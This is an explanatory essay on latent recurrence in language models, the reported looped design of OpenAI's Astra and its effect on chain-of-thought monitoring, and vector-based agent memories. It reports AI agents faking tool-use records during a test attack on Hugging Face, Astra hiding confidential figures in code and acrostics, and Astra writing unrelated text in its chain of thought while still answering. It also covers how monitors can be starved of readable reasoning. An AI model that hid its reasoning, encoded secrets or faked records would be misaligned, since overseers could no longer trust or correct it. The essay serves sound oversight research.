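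The amount of text removed doesn't reliably predict the time saved. Liu and colleagues trained a small model to turn search results into a few vectors for a web-search agent. On one set of questions, the agent's input shrank by 88% but its running time fell by only 33%, from 96 to 65 seconds. Text summaries shrank the input by 58% but increased the running time to 121 seconds, presumably because another model had to write them.

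A takeoff forecast needs an estimate of how much more research a company's agents would finish with the same chips if they used vectors instead of text. *AI 2027* doesn't estimate this separately, and a factor of 1,000 in bits per step isn't enough to calculate it.

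## How does a model feed its own vectors back, and has a frontier developer done it?

Researchers have built latent recurrence in two main ways. In one, the model feeds a vector back between one token and the next, so the vector takes the place of a written word. In the other, it runs some of its layers several times before it produces each token. The two methods differ greatly in how long they let a model reason without writing anything down. *AI 2027* describes the first. According to press reports, OpenAI used the second in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

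### A vector in place of the next word

*AI 2027* illustrates its version with a figure from Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), a method that Hao and colleagues at Meta published in 2024. Where an ordinary model would start the next pass from the embedding of the token it has just picked, Coconut uses the last hidden state itself as the next input. If *x* is the input to a pass, *h* is the top hidden state and *E* is the embedding table, then

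$$x_{t+1} = E[\text{token chosen from } h_t] \quad \text{becomes} \quad x_{t+1} = h_t$$

A marker in the text switches the model into this mode. After a fixed number of vectors, another marker switches it back, and the model writes its answer in words.

With Coconut, the eight-layer model in the arithmetic puzzle from the first section wouldn't have to write down 22, and would get to 34 halfway through the next pass. It could do a 100-step version of the puzzle in 25 passes without writing any numbers.

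A model doesn't learn this from ordinary text, which contains no such vectors. Hao and colleagues began with written solutions and replaced them with vectors one step at a time, over several rounds of training. They used GPT-2, a model from 2019 with only 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model got 34.1% right with Coconut, 42.9% when it wrote out its working, and 16.5% when it answered at once. Coconut was quicker than writing out the working, using about 8 steps per problem instead of 25 tokens, but less accurate. Without the gradual training, Coconut scored 14.4%, no better than answering at once.

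It did much better than written reasoning on ProsQA, a logic test that the team designed, scoring 97.0% against 77.5%. Each problem links invented categories with statements such as "every X is a Y", and the model has to work out which of two categories an individual belongs to. A written step commits the model to one chain of links. When Hao and colleagues converted some of the vectors into word probabilities, they found the probability spread over several chains at once, as if the model were searching them in parallel.

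Later work is divided on whether the vectors do the reasoning. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, found that tampering with a written chain of thought had a clear effect on the answers, while tampering with Coconut's vectors had very little. When the data contained a misleading pattern, Coconut models also tended to exploit it. The team concluded that the vectors were mostly placeholders. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that a two-layer transformer can search a web of links by holding many branches in one vector, and they saw the same strategy emerge in a small trained model. Both results can be right, because the vectors can support a search when the task requires one, and a model may still learn to ignore them when a shortcut gives the same answer.

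### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth leaves the tokens alone and makes the stack taller. Huginn, an experimental model from 2025 with 3.5 billion parameters, shows how. It has only eight distinct layers. The first two process the incoming token, the next four form a block that repeats, and the last two turn the result into scores for the next token. On each loop, the block receives its own previous output together with the processed input, so that it doesn't lose track of what it is working on. With *r* loops, a token passes through

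$$2 + 4r + 2$$

layers. The developers varied *r* during training around an average of 32, which gives 132 layers from the weights of eight. The user can choose a different number of loops afterwards, or let the model stop early on easy tokens.

Huginn trained on ordinary text, so it didn't need worked solutions converted into vectors. Its scores rose as it ran more loops, and they kept rising for longer on harder problems than on easy ones. The developers also tracked the vectors from loop to loop and found that some moved in regular patterns, including rotations when the model handled numbers.

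Rotating vectors hint at step-by-step calculation but don't demonstrate it. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave Huginn arithmetic problems and checked whether the intermediate result appeared in its vectors before the final answer, as it would in a written solution. They found little evidence that it did. Running more loops improved performance on these problems only slightly, and Huginn did far worse than models that wrote out their steps.

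Ouro, a pair of looped models from ByteDance and academic partners (2025), is better evidence for the method. The models have 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion parameters and run their whole stack of layers four times. After training on 7.7 trillion tokens, they matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. The developers found that looping didn't help a model store more facts but did help it combine the facts it had. The versions built for reasoning still write a chain of thought, which they can do because a looped model produces a token after its last loop, just as an ordinary model does at the end of its stack.

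A loop also ends when the model finishes processing the token. Suppose the eight-layer model from the puzzle ran its stack twice per token. It would have 16 layers, enough for eight steps, and could reach 34 without writing anything down. But on the 100-step puzzle it would still have to write down a number every eight steps. Later tokens could use what it worked out in the second loop only at the same height or above, as in an ordinary 16-layer transformer.

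Huginn can get around this limit by letting different loops share the same entries in the KV cache, which also saves memory. A later token's first loop may then read something that an earlier token's last loop computed, so unwritten reasoning can continue from one token to the next. A developer who adopted looping for efficiency, then shared the cache as a seemingly minor memory saving, could therefore end up with something closer to *AI 2027*'s recurrence.

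### Why one design is so much cheaper to train

When a transformer trains on existing text, every token is already available. To predict the fifth token, the model needs only the first four, so it can process all the positions at once, layer by layer. This is no longer possible if each position also needs the vector that the model produced at the previous position. The model then has to finish position three before it can start position four, and position four before position five.

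Take a text of 4,096 tokens and a model with 64 layers:

| Design | Layer steps that must run one after another | Total arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 64 | 1× |
| Whole stack looped twice | 128 | 2× |
| Vector fed back at every token | 4,096 × 64 = 262,144 | About 1× |

In the last row, the amount of arithmetic hardly changes, but the chips can't do it efficiently. With 1,000 such texts in a batch, the chips can process about 4 million tokens together at each layer of an ordinary model. With token-to-token feedback, they can process only 1,000 at a time, and have to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each of the 4,096 passes.

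Developers can reduce the number of sequential passes. Coconut feeds back only a handful of vectors per problem, so a problem with six vectors takes seven passes instead of thousands. Another option is to process the whole text in parallel a few times, giving each pass the top-layer vectors from the previous one. After *k* passes, the first *k* positions have the exact vectors and the rest have approximations. This takes *k* times as much arithmetic but keeps the chips busy.

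Looping needs no such tricks. It adds only the computation for the extra layers, and every token still goes through in parallel. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Looping saves memory because the model has fewer weights, but running one layer twice takes as much arithmetic as running two layers once. Any saving in computing power therefore has to come indirectly, for example because the model needs to write fewer tokens.

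The comparison changes with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good results. The model has to write each attempt one token at a time anyway, so feeding back a vector at each step adds almost no time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this feedback makes learning from existing text ten times slower and doesn't slow reinforcement learning. Training then takes 9.1 times as long if reinforcement learning was a tenth of the original training time, but 3.7 times as long if it was seven tenths. This is why *AI 2027* expected the trade-off to look much better by April 2027.

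But a larger share of reinforcement learning only reduces the penalty, because the trainer still has to adjust the weights after each attempt. For an ordinary model, this takes one parallel pass. The trainer can also use a parallel pass for a recurrent model by saving the vectors from the attempt and treating them as fixed inputs, but then the model gets no direct signal about how to write more useful vectors. To provide that signal, the trainer has to work back through the whole chain in order.

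A developer could also pretrain an ordinary model and add the feedback later, as Hao and colleagues did with GPT-2. Alexander points out on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that such a model would have no examples of reasoning in vectors to learn from. A model can learn to use a written chain of thought because human writing is full of people thinking aloud, trying an approach and dropping it.

### What is known about Astra

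On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built Astra with recurrent depth. Hashim notes that the claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. The Information also reported that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the chain of thought legible. The article's reporter later stressed that Astra's reasoning could still be monitored and that the concern was what would happen as the technique spread.

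Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X about four hours later. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong forum post, reproduces his statement. He wanted to prevent a race towards unmonitorable models "kicked off by confused reporting". The one technical fact he gave was that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4".

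He didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and when Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred him back to the same post. His colleagues' statements are harder to reconcile. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability and now works at OpenAI, wrote that it would be a dark day when a leading company trained a recurrent model at the frontier, and that "this day is not today". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, said it was false that the company is using neuralese models. Their colleague Joshua Achiam would neither confirm nor deny the reporting.

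These statements are consistent if Korbak and Carroll mean recurrence that replaces the chain of thought, and the others mean a few extra loops within each token. This is an inference, because OpenAI hasn't published a description of the architecture. According to Kahn, Pachocki promised to give more details later. OpenAI revised the model's system card (its report on the model's safety tests) several times in September, most recently on the 29th, but none of the listed revisions concerns the architecture.

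The depth of a computation graph normally means the longest chain of operations in it. If Pachocki measured the chain from one written token to the next, Astra can't be passing vectors along through long stretches of text, because its depth would then grow with every token. A chain of 1,000 vectors would be about 1,000 times as deep as a single pass. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't convert his factor of two into an actual depth. He also didn't compare Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which would better show what the new design changed.

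Alexander says on Astral Codex Ten that he is guessing at the missing numbers. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, Astra might have the equivalent of 180. He then imagines an evil plot that takes 1,000 layers of processing. A model that has to write something down every 100 layers will leave about ten notes, so a monitor can catch it. A model with 1,000 layers leaves none, whether the developer built them separately or looped a smaller number. On this view, looping is no worse for safety than the extra layers companies have been adding for years without anyone objecting.

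*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post, makes the same argument by comparing a 32-layer model looped twice with a 64-layer model run once. The looped model might be slightly easier to monitor, since using the same weights twice restricts what it can compute. But the post also raises a worry that doesn't apply to ordinary layers, which is that OpenAI might have trained Astra to use many loops and then limited the number. Whether OpenAI could raise the number again would depend on how it trained Astra. Huginn's developers trained it with a varying number of loops so that users could choose how many to run, while Ouro got worse when its developers ran it for more than the four loops used in training. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the two Astra resembles.

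### Why safety researchers were alarmed

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote that the reported architecture "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He said that the details weren't public and that the recurrence seemed limited, so Astra would still depend on its chain of thought to some degree. His main fear was that if companies kept adding loops, models could do all or nearly all of their reasoning where nobody can read it.

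In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, and Greenblatt was among the outsiders who investigated. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes him on how heavily the investigation relied on the agents' chains of thought. The agents had also been faking records of their tool use. He argued that with more room to reason privately, they could have built an elaborate false story without leaving signs of it in their text.

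Others objected to the precedent. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. His objection had some basis, since Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper with Korbak and colleagues that asked developers to protect chain-of-thought monitoring. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and going further.

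Pachocki's reply eased some of the alarm. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, first called the news "very bad if true" and pointed out that neuralese started only in March 2027 in their scenario. He later called the clarification "great news" because the change appeared to be a minor increase in opaque serial depth. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but asked him to work on an industry-wide standard because other companies might not keep it low. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but he was worried about a slippery slope to a large number of loops.

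One researcher, who posts as xuan, had argued from the start that people were overreacting, because recurrent depth only lets a model do more computation before each token, much as extra layers would. She said she would change her mind if Astra ran the equivalent of around 100 full passes before each token, but thought this unlikely because such a model would be hard to train. That is a sensible threshold, and Pachocki's factor of two is far below it, though the only public evidence for his figure is his own statement. Dean Ball, a policy writer who joined OpenAI, said the argument showed the need for independent experts to inspect a company's architecture and report what they find, instead of people arguing on social media with almost no facts.

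### Astra became harder to monitor anyway

Two days after the report, OpenAI released Astra and published its test results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than Sol but doesn't mention recurrent depth.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a second model monitored Astra and answered questions such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer or whether Astra had cheated on a coding task. One version of the monitor saw only the chain of thought, another saw only the actions and final output, and a third saw everything. The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning when it saw only the chain of thought, and generally worse when it saw everything, but better when it saw only the actions and final output.

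Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought. More of them were empty or nearly so, which left the monitor little to read. When OpenAI compared chains of the same length, much of the gap disappeared. It remained in two of the tests, on destructive actions and on health questions in which a patient's opinion could sway the answer. In these, something in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a reason that didn't mention it.

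The better score from actions alone is less reassuring than it sounds. In one test, both models had to hide confidential figures in a document. Sol used acrostics and image captions. Astra usually put the figures in comments, in a conspicuous code, and the monitor caught it more often. OpenAI attributes this to Astra being worse at hiding the figures, not less intent on hiding them.

Astra is also far better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave the models problems along with an instruction about how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was "the masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else. Sol's chain of thought expressed concern about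 the odd instruction and then discussed a candidate. Astra's described sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, and Astra still gave the right answer.

In that example, anyone can read Astra's chain of thought, but it contains nothing about how Astra found the answer. This can happen only on questions that Astra can answer without writing out its reasoning, but there are now more of those. OpenAI points to tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which suggest that the length of task Astra can do without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. The institute warned that the estimate might be too high if some of the problems had been in Astra's training data.

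When OpenAI told Astra to work on a separate maths problem in secret, a monitor that saw everything and was looking for such work always detected it. OpenAI thinks this suggests that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that this is too optimistic, because innocent notes can help with a hidden plan. For example, someone plotting a revolution can safely write down train times in a notebook that the secret police will read.

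### Did the loops cause the decline?

In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes didn't cause the rise in Astra's control over its chain of thought, and fairly confident that it hadn't put significant direct pressure on the content of that chain in training. Korbak attributes the broader fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) attributes the trend to several changes. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and better pretraining lets them do more without writing out their reasoning.

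The last of these makes it hard to rule out the architecture completely as a cause. OpenAI found that a model's control over its chain of thought correlates with its ability to do without one. Extra depth increases that ability almost by definition, since it gives the model more steps before it has to write. Loops could therefore contribute to the decline through what OpenAI describes as a gain in capability. The same would be true of a larger ordinary model. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, makes this comparison with Luna and Sol, the smaller and larger models in the GPT-5.6 family. He argues that reusing layers doesn't suppress a visible chain of thought, though a model that loops more may need fewer written steps.

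*Astra is hard to monitor* doubts that capability alone explains the drop. The post estimates that Astra's general ability should have let it do tasks of five to nine minutes without a chain of thought, but the institute measured about 30 minutes. It also notes that OpenAI had reported in March that reinforcement learning reduced control over the chain of thought, while Astra's control increased during that training. Something else had changed, though the post doesn't claim to know what. If Pachocki's figure is right, a modest increase in depth seems a weak explanation for a tenfold jump. Training the same model with and without the loops would test this directly, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

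### Is this the recurrence in AI 2027?

*AI 2027* defines its recurrence loosely enough to cover Astra. It describes passing the residual stream back to the model's early layers, which a looped transformer does. But the rest of its explanation is about a vector passed from one token to the next. That design prevents parallel training and gives the model a chain of thought made of vectors, while a looped transformer does neither. The table compares the two designs.

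| Feature | *AI 2027*'s recurrence | Astra | Basis for the claim about Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A late vector returns to an earlier layer | Yes | Reportedly yes | Press report, which OpenAI hasn't denied |
| The vector carries reasoning from token to token | Yes | Probably not | Inference from Pachocki's depth figure |
| Reasoning between readable points | Grows with each vector | At most about twice GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement, which nobody outside has verified |
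| Readable chain of thought | People need a translation | Yes, but shorter and sometimes empty | Test results and samples from OpenAI |
| Memory made of vectors | Yes | Unknown | No report either way |

The fourth row contradicts Kahn's claim that a looped transformer's only output in natural language is its final answer. OpenAI prints Astra's chains of thought in the system card, and some of them are in plain English.

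A model can do far more serial work between tokens by passing vectors back to itself than by looping its layers. If a 120-layer model loops enough to double its depth, it can do 240 layers of work before it has to produce a token. If it instead passes itself 1,000 vectors in a row, it does 120,000. Only the second exceeds 100,000 heavy serial operations between readable points, the limit in Fabien Roger's proposed test for whether a model still reasons the way today's models do.

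The factor of 1,000 in bits per step doesn't apply to Astra either, because a loop passes a vector between layers within a single token, as ordinary layers already do.

So Astra is little evidence for or against the forecast. *AI 2027* expected companies to adopt neuralese when the loss of parallel training became small enough to accept, but OpenAI appears to have chosen a design that keeps parallel training. Its choice does show that a leading company will use some form of latent recurrence in its best model, despite objections from researchers who wanted a firm limit. Other leading companies may do the same. Raschka compares Astra's reported design with Nanbeige 4.2, another language model that repeats its layers.

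A company that has started to loop may not want to go much further. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains that every extra loop uses computing power that could have gone to more written reasoning, so the best number of loops for a fixed amount of computing power may be small. He also asked Fable, an AI model from Anthropic, to estimate the gains. It estimated that doubling the depth with loops would gain 0.03 of a GPT generation, while doubling the number of real layers would gain about 0.25. An AI's guess is weak evidence, but the direction fits Ouro, where looping improved the models' use of their knowledge without adding to it. Moving to *AI 2027*'s version would also require feeding vectors back across tokens, which would bring back the training inefficiency that looping avoids.

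## What would a memory made of vectors look like?

A vector that a model feeds back to itself is lost when the task ends unless something stores it. *AI 2027* gives Agent-3 a long-term memory made of vectors, but doesn't explain how the agents would write to it or find anything in it. Researchers have tried several designs that could serve as this kind of memory, and the table compares them with text memory.

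| Design | What it stores | When it changes | How the model reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text memory | Notes, summaries or transcripts | When an agent or its software writes something | As text in its prompt |
| Saved or trained KV cache | Keys and values for a document or conversation | When someone saves or retrains it | Through attention |
| Fixed-size state | One block of numbers for everything so far | With each new input | By combining it with a query |
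| Weights that change during use | A small network inside the model | With each new input | By running the network on a query |

Every transformer already builds a memory of vectors, its KV cache, but normally only for the text it is processing. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory methods, counts the cache as long-term memory only when a system stores it and uses it again in later sessions. Fixed-size states and changing weights also tend to last for a single text, so they too must be stored and reused.

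### The text memory that vectors would replace

*KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) compares the main kinds of memory for AI assistants. Mem0 extracts facts from a conversation and stores them instead of the dialogue. MemGPT summarises older messages and keeps the originals where the agent can search them. MemPalace keeps every word and retrieves the passages that look relevant. Some of these systems use vectors to search, but the model gets text back, so an overseer can read what the agent remembers.

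Text memories can lose a lot of information. In one test with 97 questions about past conversations, GPT-4o got 92% right when it read the whole history. ChatGPT, running the same model with its memory feature, got 58%, and Coze, another commercial assistant, got 33%. ChatGPT often recorded the right fact and then altered it while compressing the history. Those products are old, but other experiments that Kfir and Kfir cite point to the same cause. In one preprint that changed only what the memory stored, the model answered 67% of questions correctly from verbatim excerpts and 45% from extracted facts. When software repeatedly summarised long conversations, the model recovered planted instructions exactly only 14% of the time, compared with about 90% when it searched the original text. For example, a summary might keep the instruction to "use type hints" in code but drop the word "everywhere".

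Giving a model more text can lower its score. The company behind Zep, another memory system, reports that GPT-4o scored 71% with Zep's retrieval and 60% with the full history. Still, most of these losses come from summarising and selecting, and an assistant can avoid summarising by keeping transcripts. A year of transcripts at 30,000 tokens a day takes up about 49 MB. A vector memory therefore has to beat a searchable transcript, which is harder than beating a summary.

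Agents on long tasks also run out of room in the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Their software then shortens the history, which developers call compaction. The simplest way is to replace the older part with a text summary.

A company could instead return the shortened history as a block of data that its customers can't read. This wouldn't show that the block contained vectors, because it might be an encrypted text summary. The company could decrypt a text summary and let a monitor read it, but if the block held vectors, the company might not know what they meant even after decrypting them.

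The size of the block only partly indicates whether it holds text or vectors. The full KV cache of a summary would be far larger than the summary's text, but a single hidden state takes up only a few kilobytes, so a small block could hold either. A block that worked equally well with an unrelated model would probably be text. Otherwise, outsiders depend on the company to disclose the format, as Redwood Research has asked companies to do for shared memories.

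### Saving what the model has already read

Kfir and Kfir propose storing each conversation twice, once as text and once as the KV cache that the model computes when it reads the text. To answer a later question, the model loads each conversation's cache separately, reads the question and writes a short answer based on that conversation alone. A final step combines the answers. The system is only a proposal, so its costs are calculated estimates and nobody has measured its accuracy.

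Loading a cache saves the model from rereading the text but gives it no more information than the text would, even if the model, the instructions and the positions of the tokens are all unchanged. For Llama-3.1-8B, the cache for a year of conversations at 30,000 tokens a day would take up 1.44 TB, about 29,000 times as much as the text. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has a more compact cache, would need 0.34 TB. Loading the full 1.44 TB at 5 GB per second would take nearly five minutes per question, so Kfir and Kfir suggest searching the text first to choose which conversations to load.

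Questions that involve two conversations are also a problem, because the model computed each cache without seeing the other conversation. Combining the caches isn't the same as reading both conversations together, so for these questions, the model goes back to the text in this design.

This would be a vector memory that people could still read, because the text behind it is always there. Agent-3's memory might have no text behind it, since Agent-3 also thinks in vectors and could store a thought it never wrote down.

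### Training a smaller cache

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, shrink the cache by training it. They freeze the model and create a small set of adjustable keys and values, called a cartridge, for each document or collection. The model then generates questions and answers about passages of the document, and the training adjusts the cartridge until the model predicts these conversations as well as it would with the passage in front of it:

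$$\min_Z \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{F}(\cdot \mid c, x_{<i}) \;\|\; \mathcal{F}_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

Here *c* is the passage, *x*<sub><*i*</sub> is the conversation so far, and *Z* is the cartridge. 𝓕 is the model's prediction of the next token when it is given the passage, and 𝓕<sub>*Z*</sub> is its prediction when it is given the cartridge instead. *D*<sub>KL</sub> measures how much the two predictions differ.

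When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a cartridge only to predict the document's text, without the generated conversations, it memorised the text almost perfectly, but the model answered other kinds of question badly. Tarasov and colleagues had much the same problem with their crammed vectors. Cartridges trained on the conversations matched the quality of having the full text in context while using 38.6 times less memory on average. One cartridge covered a textbook of 484,000 tokens, although the model's context window was only 128,000.

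How small a cartridge can usefully be depends on the material it stores. *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) gave each document its own cartridge and tested different sizes. On questions about patient records, accuracy was 87% with the right patient's text and 77% with a cartridge a hundredth of the size. On calculations from company earnings reports, accuracy was 67% with the text, 63% with a cartridge half the size, and 23% with one a hundredth of the size. An agent that needed exact numbers from its past experiments would have to keep much larger memories, or keep the numbers as text.

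Writing a cartridge is also slow. For an 8-billion-parameter model, it took about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, though with unoptimised code. This is reasonable for a textbook or codebase that people will ask about thousands of times, but far too slow for a note at the end of every task. If each of the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 stored one long document this way, the writing would take 800,000 GPU-hours.

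A bigger difficulty for a memory bank is that separately trained cartridges may not work together. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of cartridges for company filings, and the model predicted answers to questions about both companies better than it did with only one cartridge. Hardalov and colleagues tried 20 at once, one for each patient. The model got 74% of questions right with only the right patient's cartridge loaded, but 26% with all 20 loaded, which was worse than the 37.5% it got with no records. When they trained the cartridges together, accuracy with all 20 rose to 78%.

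*Cartridges++* (2026) reports that even one cartridge can harm answers to questions unrelated to its document, and adds a component that decides whether to load one. Eyuboglu and colleagues had found hardly any harm on a general knowledge test, where accuracy fell from 54.7% to 54.3% as they made the cartridge larger. But a bank that thousands of agents consult for different jobs would need some way to avoid loading irrelevant memories.

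### One state for everything so far

A cache grows with every token. A fixed-size state stays the same size because the model adds each new item to the same block of numbers. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, write the simplest version as

$$M_t = M_{t-1} + k_t^{\top} v_t, \qquad y_t = q_t M_t$$

The model stores the value *v* under the key *k* by adding their product to the memory *M*. It reads the memory by multiplying *M* by a query *q*.

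Suppose a key has two numbers and a value has one. The model stores 5 under the key (1, 0) and 8 under (0, 1), which makes the memory (5, 8). The query (1, 0) returns 5. The model then stores 10 under (0.6, 0.8). This adds (6, 8), so the memory becomes (11, 16), and the query (1, 0) returns 11 instead of 5. The third item changed the result for the first because their keys overlap. Real states are much larger, and models can learn to overwrite or fade old items, but no state of fixed size can keep an unlimited amount of text exactly.

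Developers can get around this by combining the state with ordinary attention. Kimi Linear, for example, is a language model with 48 billion parameters and 27 layers. Kfir and Kfir count 20 layers that keep a fixed-size state and seven that keep a compact KV cache.

BDH-CQ, a small model from the company Pathway, combines a fixed-size memory with latent recurrence. Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues (2026), in *BDH-CQ*, tested it on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a rule and the solver has to apply it to a new grid. The model reads the pairs in order and updates its memory *S* after each one. It then works on the new grid in a separate set of vectors, *H*, which it revises several times while consulting the memory:

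$$S_t = U(S_{t-1}, D_t), \qquad H_{r+1} = F(H_r, S_K)$$

*D*<sub>*t*</sub> is the *t*-th demonstration, and *S*<sub>*K*</sub> is the memory after the last one. *U* and *F* are fixed parts of the trained model, so its weights don't change as it learns a puzzle's rule. The model outputs only the finished grid, without writing down any intermediate reasoning.

With 150 million parameters, BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 puzzles in the public evaluation set (29.5%) when it had two attempts at each. It solved 97 with its first answer. Pathway's main claim is that BDH-CQ costs $0.0007 per puzzle, compared with $0.04 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a much larger OpenAI model that scored 34.2% on a low effort setting. However, OpenAI has since cut Luna's price by 80%, and the paper elsewhere gives $0.00265 per puzzle for the same BDH-CQ score. On those figures, BDH-CQ is about three times cheaper than Luna instead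 of 57 times.

Researchers from Bielik AI and New York University reproduced the score without access to the model's weights, but they also co-wrote the paper. The exact update rules and the size of the memory are trade secrets, so outsiders can't work out how much it could hold.

Engdahl and colleagues also tested the memory more directly. In one test, the demonstrations defined a new way to swap up to eight colours, and BDH-CQ applied it correctly to all 96 new sequences. This shows that the memory can bind new associations reliably, but the rule was small. Eight colours can be rearranged in 40,320 ways, so the rule contains about 15 bits of information, slightly less than the maximum for a single token.

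The model had more trouble with longer or combined operations. After seeing examples with up to four bars, it nearly always sorted five bars by height correctly, but with eight bars it got only one of 24 outputs right. In a follow-up with eight bars, adding an eight-bar demonstration raised its score from 0 to 13 out of 24. It reflected a pattern correctly every time, but when it also had to move the pattern, it succeeded in 47 of 72 cases.

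BDH-CQ shows that a model can take in a new rule through a fixed-size memory and apply it without putting its reasoning into words. But it is weak evidence for the kind of memory in *AI 2027*, because the model trained specifically on puzzles of this kind and its memory has to last for only a few grids. A test of long-term memory would require the model to learn something in one task and use it many tasks later. Pathway says early experiments with models of up to 600 billion parameters follow the usual scaling trends in pretraining, but its ARC-AGI-1 result comes from the small model.

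### Weights that change during use

In Titans, Behrouz and colleagues replace the block of numbers with a small neural network. The network learns while the model is in use. For each new input, it tries to produce the right value from the key, and the model adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error:

$$\ell = \lVert M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2, \qquad M_t = (1 - \alpha_t)M_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell$$

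The gradient ∇*ℓ* gives the direction in which to adjust the weights. It is large when the input is surprising, so surprising inputs change the weights more. The model also sets how much to learn (*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>) and how much to forget (*α*<sub>*t*</sub>). In the full version, part of each adjustment carries over to the next step, so the memory also stores what comes just after a surprise. To read the memory, the model runs the small network on a query without changing its weights.

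*Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) calls these "fast weights". The slow weights, which the model learned in training and keeps fixed, determine what the fast weights learn. The fast weights belong to one sequence of text, so to make the memory last, a developer would have to save them at the end of the sequence and load them again next time.

Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans did better than other recurrent models and could find a fact in more than 2 million tokens of text, but their largest model had only 760 million parameters. *Titans Revisited* (2025) found the results hard to reproduce because the original team had released no code and left several design choices unclear. In mid-2025, Eyuboglu and colleagues objected that such designs had to be trained from scratch, had not been tested in large models, and were worse than attention at tasks requiring exact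 recall.

Later work tries to improve what the memory learns. In *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026), the fast weights learn to predict the model's own hidden state at the next position. *Delayed Supervision* trains the model with questions about earlier text, so that the slow weights learn to store what will be useful later. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) updates different parts of the memory at different speeds. The fast parts adapt quickly and soon forget, while the slow parts keep information longer and can help restore some of what the fast parts lost. Like *AI 2027*, the paper compares today's language models to people who can't form new long-term memories.

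### Sharing one bank among many agents

Each of these designs gets harder to manage when many agents write to the same memory. If every entry is a separate cache, two agents can add entries at the same time, just as they can save two files. But loading both entries causes trouble for another agent, because neither entry reflects the other. The results with 20 patients suggest that agents might also have to learn to use their memories together, which is difficult if thousands of new memories arrive every hour.

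A different problem with a single shared state is that simultaneous corrections can add up. Suppose the memory returns 5 for some fact, and two agents discover at the same moment that it should return 7. Each calculates that the value needs to rise by 2. If the memory applies both changes, it will return 9. The agents could take turns, but then 200,000 copies of Agent-3 would have to queue to write. Each team of agents could instead keep its own state, but then the teams would share less.

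Updating the model can also make stored vectors unusable. Kfir and Kfir treat a stored cache as invalid after any change to the model's weights, because the new model would have computed different keys and values. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day. If it did the same with Agent-3, the whole bank could be out of date by the next day. Old vectors might still work after a small update, but OpenBrain would have to test this each time.

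Keeping the text that each entry was made from would solve most of this. If each of the 200,000 copies had stored one 1,000-token note, the new model could read them all in about an hour on a server as fast as the eight-GPU one that Ibrahim studied. But overseers could then read the notes too. The bank in *AI 2027* would be hardest to oversee if it stored only the vectors, without the original text, but it would then also be hardest to carry over to a new model.

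Access is simple to control when entries are separate, because the bank can check which agent is requesting an entry before returning it. The separate banks in *AI 2027* could work this way. However, a summary's cache entries can contain traces of the report behind it, so a summary that leaves out confidential names may be safe to share as text but not as vectors. If the memory is a single blended state, there may be no separate entries to restrict.

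Agent-3's memory is a detachable module, so OpenBrain can wipe one copy's memory or lock the whole bank, as it does in the slowdown ending. Removing one fact is harder, because deleting the entry where an agent first stored it leaves traces in entries that agents made after reading it. Hardalov and colleagues point out that changing one document in a cartridge that covers a whole collection requires encoding the entire collection again. Titans can fade or completely clear its memory, but its forgetting control doesn't target individual facts. *Learning to Remember* recommends testing whether compressed caches can support updating and forgetting at all.

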